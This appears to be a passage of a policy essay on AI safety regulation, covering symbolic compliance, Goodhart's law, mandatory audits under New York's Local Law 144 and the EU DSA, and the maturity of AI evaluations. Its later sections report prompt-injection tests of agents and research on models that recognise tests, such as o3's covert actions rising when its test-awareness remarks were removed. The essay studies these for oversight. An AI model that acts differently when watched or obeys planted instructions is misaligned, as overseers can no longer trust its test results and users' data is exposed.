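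This doesn't show that deference decided the cases, because a judge might choose the winner first and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues offer two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. The association was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in a set of 450 opinions on employers' requests to win without a trial, where judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour. Whatever the judges' reasons, other employers could read the opinions and conclude that a policy would protect them.

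In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) identifies conditions that encourage this kind of symbolic compliance. Legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec lists three in her review of the book: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for companies. Regulation of frontier AI seems likely to meet all three. If a law required "reasonable" precautions, developers might point to a safety framework or an AEF-1 evaluation as proof of compliance. That would be fair if a court read the evaluation, but if it only noted that one existed, Birch's four-day test could protect Birch nearly as well as Alder's six-week test would protect Alder.

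### Rewarding what can be measured

More precise measures bring their own problem. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government relies on them to control the economy. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply his observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that carries a reward or a penalty.

Cheating is the simplest way for a measure to lose its value. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) mention this case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, but they mainly study a problem that arises even if everyone is honest. Teachers paid by test scores may put more time into basic skills and less into curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't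 cover. Students' education could then get worse even if their scores were accurate.

In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task, *m*, and an unmeasured task, *u*. The employer pays a fixed wage *b* plus a bonus of *a* for each unit of measured output. The value of the job to the worker is then:

*a·m* + *b* − *C*(*m* + *u*) − ½*ra*²*σ*²

*C* is the personal cost of the effort, which depends only on the total. The last term is the cost of an uncertain income, where *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk and *σ*² is the amount of random error in the measure.

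If the worker moves an hour from *u* to *m*, the total effort stays the same but the expected bonus rises by *a*. Any bonus, however small, therefore gives the worker a reason to move every hour into measured work. Without a bonus, the worker gains nothing from the move and may as well divide the time as the employer asks. If the unmeasured task is important enough, and people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. This can be true even when the measure of *m* is very good.

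In practice, people don't shift their effort this freely, because they tire of one task and many care about doing the whole job well. But Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that the case for rewarding one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. A better test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may therefore make a reward for passing it more dangerous, if nobody can measure the other risks the same staff should be working on.

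They also suggest remedying this by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An AI company could give one team the required tests and another the risks that no test covers, with the second team's pay not tied to scores. This would let the second team focus on those risks, but it wouldn't protect the team's budget, because managers under pressure to pass the tests could still move its people to the first team.

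### A worked example

Like a bonus, a legal minimum can divert effort when a firm has a fixed number of hours for safety. In an invented example, a firm spends *m* hours on risks that a standard measures and *u* hours on risks that it does not. Its safety is √*m* + √*u*, so the first hours on either kind of risk help more than later ones.

| Firm and rule | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Safety |
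|---|---|---|---|
| Careless firm, no minimum | 10 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Careless firm, minimum of 40 | 40 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Careful firm, no minimum | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Careful firm, minimum of 40 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Careful firm, minimum of 90 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |

The minimum of 40 hours makes the careless firm much safer and has no effect on the careful firm, which already does more. The minimum of 90 makes the careful firm less safe, because the firm has only 100 hours and has to take 40 of them from unmeasured risks, where they were doing more good. In this model, any minimum up to 50 hours can help the careless firm without harming the careful one.

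A high minimum can still be better overall. If the careless firm met the minimum of 90 and kept its 10 unmeasured hours, it would also reach 12.6. It would gain 6.3, while the careful firm would lose 1.5. The overall effect depends on how many firms of each kind there are and which could do the most damage. If the careful firms build the most powerful models, a small loss of safety at those firms might matter more than a larger gain at the careless ones.

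The example depends on several assumptions:

- The careless firm finds 30 extra hours to meet the lower minimum. If it dropped its 10 unmeasured hours to help pay for them, its safety would be √40, or 6.3, which is exactly where it started.
- The careful firm cannot add hours. If it could meet the higher minimum and keep 50 hours for unmeasured risks, its safety would rise to 16.6.
- The careful firm does not treat the minimum as a target. If it cut its measured work from 50 hours to 40 and saved the difference, its safety would fall to 13.4.
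- Both kinds of risk matter equally, and work on one teaches the firm nothing about the other. In practice, a required test might reveal a problem that nobody was looking for.
- The hours are real. Forty hours of filling in forms would add nothing.

Nobody knows the actual numbers for AI companies. The example shows how a stricter standard could reduce safety and which facts would determine whether it does.

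### Crash tests and emissions tests

Car testing shows what manufacturers do about the parts of a problem that a test leaves out. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American insurers, introduced a crash test in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles earned a "good" rating.

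IIHS next took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only one would have been rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the door came open and the structure intruded up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016), the technical paper on these crashes, identifies greater intrusion as the main reason for the lower ratings.

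Visual inspection would not have been enough to find the problem. Only two of the seven vehicles looked different on the two sides after engineers removed the bumper covers. Two others looked symmetrical, but their structure was pushed in substantially further on the passenger's side, probably because the makers had used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side.

Seven vehicles are a small sample, but another result supports the view that the test caused the difference. IIHS put two of the models, including the RAV4, through an older test that involves 40% of the car's width, and both protected the passenger well. Countries that drive on the left run that older test on the other side of the car, so makers who sell worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides for it. Only IIHS ran the newer test.

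This doesn't show that passengers became less safe, because IIHS had no earlier passenger-side results for these models. It had also encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. The pattern looks more like the careless firm in the example, whose measured work rises while its unmeasured work stays the same. Rear seats have a similar history. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that in newer vehicles belted passengers in the second row are at higher risk of fatal injury than those in front, because front seats improved and rear seats did not keep up.

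Drivers probably did benefit. *IIHS Small Overlap Front Crash Test Makes Impact*, an article on Cars.com, reports that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. IIHS adjusted this figure for the vehicle's type and weight and for who was driving, but buyers of safer cars may drive more carefully in ways the adjustment misses.

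The gap on the passenger's side was also fixable. IIHS began rating passenger protection in 2017, according to its *About our tests*. Its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that virtually every vehicle the institute tests now earns a good rating on both sides. When the programme began, only about 10% earned one on the driver's side alone. The fix worked because someone knew what the test had left out and could build another test for it.

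Emissions testing in Europe went wrong in a different way, because official figures became a worse guide to cars' emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. If a typical car's official figure had fallen by 30% over that period, its emissions on the road would have fallen by only about 9%.

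EU limits and national car taxes both relied on the official carbon dioxide figure, so makers had good reason to lower it. They could do this legally, for example by starting the test with a fully charged battery so that the engine used less fuel to recharge it. The test also left out ordinary uses of fuel such as air conditioning. The gap between official and real carbon dioxide emissions did not depend on Volkswagen's illegal software, which recognised a test for a different pollutant and changed how the engine ran. The EU began to replace the laboratory test with a more realistic one in 2017.

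The emissions case is the more worrying of the two for an AI standard. An evaluator can warn readers about what a test doesn't cover, as IIHS eventually did. But a score that improves only under test conditions looks like a real improvement until someone checks it against ordinary use.

### How paperwork can change practice

Other scholars think this literature underrates paperwork. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012 that a policy adopted for show can become real over time. A company that creates a safety office has to hire someone to run it, and that person may believe in the job. The office keeps records, and employees and outsiders start to expect the company to do what it has promised. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, also argues that turning civil rights law into management procedures "is not always detrimental".

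Some of the best evidence comes from the same court cases. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a woman claimed that her employer had denied her a promotion because of her sex. The company replied that she was married to another employee and that it had a policy against employing relatives. The judge read the policy, checked how the company had used it, and found that her promotion would not have broken its terms, that nobody had mentioned it to her before she complained, and that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there. She won, but her case would probably have been harder to prove without a written policy and a record of how the company applied it.

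This was part of a pattern in which employees were far more likely to win when judges examined a policy and found it inadequate. A policy can therefore help either side, depending on whether anyone examines it. METR's AEF-1 disclosures are already a small example in AI, because they gave Bak-Coleman the evidence for his criticism.

The type of policy matters too. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who found that the number of women and minority managers increased under hiring and promotion goals with timetables, which employers had to answer to the government for, and that diversity training and networking programmes did little. Weaker rules can sometimes work too, as the state planning laws for toxic chemicals suggest.

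It is hard to say how often paperwork becomes practice, because policies that changed a company after ten years are easier to find than those that were ignored, which usually attract no attention. The process may also be too slow for AI, where a company could release several generations of models before its safety office had any influence.

Bromley and Powell also describe a gap between means and ends. An organisation may follow its policy faithfully and achieve nothing, because the policy has little to do with its goal. More enforcement would not fix this. A complete and honest STREAM report on a badly chosen test would have the same fault.

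## What have laws requiring AI audits produced?

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that New York City was the first government to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers, but only Illinois's requires an audit. The New York and EU audits have run long enough to show how companies, auditors and regulators behave when audits are mandatory.

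### Hiring tools in New York

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers that use a tool covered by the law must have an independent auditor check it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

The main result of these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

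US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method may discriminate, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. If the tool had advanced only five of the women, the employer could publish a ratio of 0.1 and still comply with the law, though it might be breaking other discrimination laws. The city hoped that applicants would avoid employers with bad results and that this would lead employers to choose fairer tools.

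### Why a missing audit need not prove a breach

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen applicant might. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers in the sample were ones that hire Cornell University's graduates, so the study gives little evidence about shops or warehouses.

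The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may have had no such tool, and others may have posted an audit where the students could not find it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than anything else it considered would need an audit.

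Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders cannot see how they use the software. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law. When the team contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York.

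Some employers probably withheld bad results. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The fines give employers little reason to publish. The fine for one violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

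### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

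The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers posted the results. The department did not follow its written procedure for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have. Researchers had already found that all 32 companies had posted an audit, so neither review covered employers that had posted nothing.

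The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. Its view that non-compliance is not widespread is hard to believe because it had barely looked for violations.

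Enforcement may have improved since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has taken a more aggressive approach to enforcement in general. These changes would strengthen enforcement of Local Law 144 only if they extended to hiring tools.

### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. Wright and colleagues, who examined 13 earlier reports, found nine low ratios out of 386. The two findings differ less than they appear to, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to count towards the 53%.

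Neither figure is a reliable measure of bias, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that a tool advanced *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and that *x* other applicants did not give their details. If all of those *x* people belonged to the group, its selection rate would be between

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

In the earlier example, suppose 50 more people applied without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50 women, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

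Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios for which they had the necessary data could really be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. Under the milder assumption that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

The law allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator instead of the tool, so a tool that strongly favoured men could still do well in such an audit.

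Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may therefore post an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants, even if its cut-off score differs from those of the other employers. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from that employer.

The formula compares each group with the most-selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits included one that did. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the basis for comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

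The law produced public evidence about tools that applicants previously knew almost nothing about, and Gerchick and colleagues used that evidence to show what was wrong with the audits. But nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because researchers have no comparable results from before it took effect and cannot see the tools that employers left unaudited.

### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

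The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it complies with the DSA. Zornetta (2026) describes the audits as a response to the long-standing problem that outsiders could not verify what platforms disclosed about themselves.

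Audits under the DSA cover the algorithms that recommend and remove content, although the DSA is not specifically an AI law. They will soon also cover ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

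Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. Bertuzzi (2024) quotes a Commission official who said the auditors had worked "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting problems.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion in the second round of audits. A service has dozens of obligations, so it can do well on most of them and still fail overall. Only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier, while the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%.

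Platforms may have improved in response to the first audits. But KPMG is one of the auditors, and these percentages appear to exclude obligations on which an auditor reached no conclusion. The second round also included four newly audited services, and two platforms had changed auditors. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025.

Auditors were most critical where they could check something definite. In 2025 they gave 43% of the services negative opinions on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can check this by comparing dates and reading the notices. The duty to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to children or public debate, is much vaguer. Only 5% of the opinions on it were negative, while 45% were positive with comments and 18% gave no conclusion.

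### What researchers criticised

The missing conclusions were often deliberate. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating the company. EY argued that the Commission might have important evidence that the auditors had not seen. That is a reasonable caveat for a report, but Holznagel sees nothing in the DSA that lets auditors skip a duty because of it. Skipping these provisions also leaves the audit without conclusions in areas where a regulator already suspects a breach.

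Where EY did give an opinion on Facebook, its criteria were mostly the text of the DSA and Facebook's own definitions. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. EY's contract excluded opinions on how to interpret the law, and Holznagel found no case in which EY challenged one of Facebook's definitions. The audit was still useful in making Facebook's threshold public.

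Auditors also did little to test the algorithms. EY inspected documents and code for YouTube's recommendation system, but expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of its algorithms. Holznagel thinks auditors should have done much more, since the DSA gives them access to the relevant data and requires them to have technical expertise.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, showed that auditors could be stricter. It applied readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear. It also gave opinions on duties under investigation and was the only auditor to find a platform in breach of its duties on systemic risk. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law.

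X then hired a different auditor, BDO (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). BDO followed its industry group's guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. According to KPMG, none of the conclusions BDO did reach on individual duties was negative. Other platforms could learn from this that a critical auditor is easy to replace, although X may have improved, and companies can have good reasons to change auditors.

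BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. EY responded to the same problem at Facebook and Instagram by giving no overall opinion. The difference between the platforms' headline results therefore came partly from their auditors.

The third round is now appearing. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would endanger adults' privacy and send people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but an auditor cannot force a platform to change.

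The Commission has fined X €120 million and AliExpress €550 million. Albert notes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, although the audits may add context. It is therefore hard to say whether the audits contributed to either fine.

### California's law after one year

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required audits of frontier developers, but the governor vetoed it. Its replacement, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as a law that mainly requires disclosure.

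The main duties in California's AI safety law fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year. They also send regulators quarterly summaries, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*. The security company ObjectSecurity says they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

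When a company releases a new frontier model, California's law requires it to publish the results of its risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the company must disclose such evaluators only "if any" were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could therefore comply by saying so.

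People disagree about how well the state can check these disclosures. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both could be right, because public bodies can have the power to investigate without being required to check every company regularly.

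Singer and colleagues give few grounds for calling SB 53 a success or a failure. They report that in the year after the law passed, AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases, but those incidents don't show how well companies followed the law. They say California still needs a stronger evaluation system and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state is still working out basic questions, such as how detailed a safety framework should be and how to sort incident reports. Contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives those reports, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

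### New York State, Illinois and the EU

New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has opened registration for developers but has not yet enforced the Act.

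Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits don't start until 2028, so they have produced no results yet. How useful they are will depend heavily on the criteria auditors use. If auditors check only whether a developer followed a framework it wrote itself, their position will be much like EY's when it relied on Facebook's definitions.

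The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a duty that is closer to outside testing than to an audit. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, and to give those evaluators adequate access, time and information.

The two main exceptions let a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could make them scarcer by setting demanding terms. Developers send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often developers use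 outside evaluators or rely on an exception. Wright and colleagues had a similar problem in New York.

### Where the laws fall short

The weaknesses concern scope (who and what a law covers), discretion (how much the regulated companies and their auditors decide for themselves), enforcement (what happens when they don't comply), and quality of evidence (how much the findings prove).

| Weakness | Local Law 144 | DSA audits | Frontier laws and the EU code |
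|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers only tools that dominate a hiring decision, and only race and sex | Leaves out services with fewer than 45 million monthly users | SB 53 can miss a capable model trained with less computing power |
| Discretion | Employers decide whether the law applies to them | Platforms define vague legal terms | Developers write the frameworks they must follow |
| Enforcement | Few complaints reached the city | Auditors skip duties under investigation, and platforms can replace them | California has no routine audit, and the EU code is voluntary |
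| Quality of evidence | Missing, pooled or random data | More checks of documents than tests of algorithms | No audits in Illinois until 2028, and few public details in the EU |

These weaknesses make each other worse. Because New York's employers decide whether the law covers them, the city cannot tell whether an employer that posts no audit is breaking the law. Better data would improve the audits that employers post, but would not help the city assess employers that post none. Under the DSA, by contrast, the Commission publishes a list of the services that need an audit, so anyone could see that Temu's was missing.

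## Is AI testing mature enough to standardise?

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the impact ratio, the agreed formula that New York City could have made auditors apply properly. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, developers describe the measurement of AI safety as relatively immature. If they are right, a law that named particular tests now might require companies to pass the wrong ones for years.

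### Does a test measure what it claims to?

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its designers say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. They argued that researchers should work out what else would be true if the test worked, and then check those predictions. For example, if a test measures a model's hacking skill, models with higher scores should get further into realistic practice networks.

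The International Network's 2025 joint test of AI agents shows how a safety test can measure something other than safety. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which a user asks an agent for something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails. On tasks about sensitive information, the smaller of the two models passed more often in Farsi than in English, by about eight percentage points. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results doubted that the model was safer in that language. The model's tools failed more often in Farsi, so it was probably worse at carrying out the hidden instruction. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at it.

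The pass rate also reflected both caution and competence, so an incompetent model could look dangerous. Testers failed agents that could not operate their tools, just as they failed agents that leaked data, and some harmless requests left out a detail that the agent needed. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The human graders also disagreed about what counted as harm, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

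### How much does the set-up matter?

The same exercise measured how much a score depends on how evaluators run the test. The UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia gave computer security puzzles to two openly released models, which they called E and F. The puzzles came from Intercode, which has 79 tasks, and Cybench, a harder set of 40. The testers ran each task ten times and changed one setting at a time.

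| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The set of puzzles | Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench. Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2% |
| The prompt | With two alternative prompts, Model E's Intercode score fell to about 62% and Model F's to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| The computing budget | Doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (chunks of text) produced almost no extra successes |
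| The randomness of the output | Between the lowest and highest settings, Model E's average Intercode score fell by 39%. Model F's changed much less |
| The tools | Scores fell slightly when the testers removed one tool, and the models mostly found a way around the loss |

The choice of puzzles mattered far more than anything else. In a statistical analysis of all the runs, the only other significant effect was that of randomness on Model E. This suggests that small differences in prompts or tools need not ruin comparisons between evaluations.

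But the result may not hold for today's models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives July 2025 as the exercise's first publication date, and Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models might make better use of a larger budget. The testers also changed the tools only mildly. For example, they removed the models' direct route to the programming language Python but left Python installed, so a model could still reach it another way. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, better access to tools consistently improves scores on the institute's own cyber tests.

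How evaluators count successes may matter as much as how they run the test, because two evaluators with identical results could publish very different scores. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did the same for 39. If a model solves a task three times out of ten, an evaluator who reports the average scores it 0.3, while one who counts any success scores it 1. The second score may be more relevant if an attacker can keep trying.

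Some failures came mostly from faults in the test setup rather than from the models. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or blocked internet access, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The report contains a similar mistake in its closing advice, which attributes the drop in accuracy at high randomness to Model F, although the detailed results show that it was Model E.

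### How quickly tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after three engineers had independently checked each problem. Developers came to report scores on it routinely when they released new models, but OpenAI stopped doing so in February 2026.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the benchmark's automatic checks were wrong. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One check rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem. Models had also seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce original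 fixes or exact details of some problems.

Together, these faults make a high score hard to interpret. The 59.4% applies only to the problems the engineers reviewed, but those 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole test. If nobody could solve them without having seen the answers, a perfect engineer would score about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so any further gains might have come largely from memory. OpenAI first suspected this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible.

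OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best models' pass rate on the public part of the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some errors lowered scores because the checks were too strict, while others raised scores by letting incomplete fixes pass.

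OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use to rank its models, but outsiders found similar problems with SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole test, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

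FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, stopped distinguishing between the best models once they could solve its problems. The best score was about 5% when the research group Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

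A saturated test can still be useful for safety. If a model correctly answered 98% of questions about making a weapon, that would be good evidence of a dangerous ability. But if every new model scored as high, evaluators would need a harder test to find out how much the danger was growing.

Lawmakers work more slowly than AI systems improve. Illinois's first mandatory audits are a little over a year away, about as long as scores on Tier 4 took to rise from 5% to 97.6%. If the state chose a test today, it might be too easy to be useful by the time auditors first used it.

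### Models that recognise tests

Some models can recognise a test and may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Evaluators sometimes find signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but a model can also recognise a test without writing about it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements of its model Mythos Preview. The model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test at a rate of 0.8%, while an analysis of its internal states found unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%.

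Whether a model recognises a test matters if that changes what it does. In an experiment, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed its remarks about tests, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. An ordinary test of o3 in that setting would have found only a little over half of the covert behaviour that appeared without the remarks.

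Models may also behave differently depending on who they think they are talking to. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko writes that the evaluator Transluce reported in August 2026 that models tended to be more cautious with people they took for AI company employees. The effects were small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the person.

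For these reasons, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's full reasoning, its internal states and versions with fewer safeguards. Outside evaluators should also be able to use any method a company has for making its model less aware of tests. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such access, but the Mythos Preview figures come from Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

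Better access might not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators also need to sample what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, because a test can reveal a danger before it causes harm, and a sample of real use can show whether the test was realistic.

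### Could a standard lock in a bad test?

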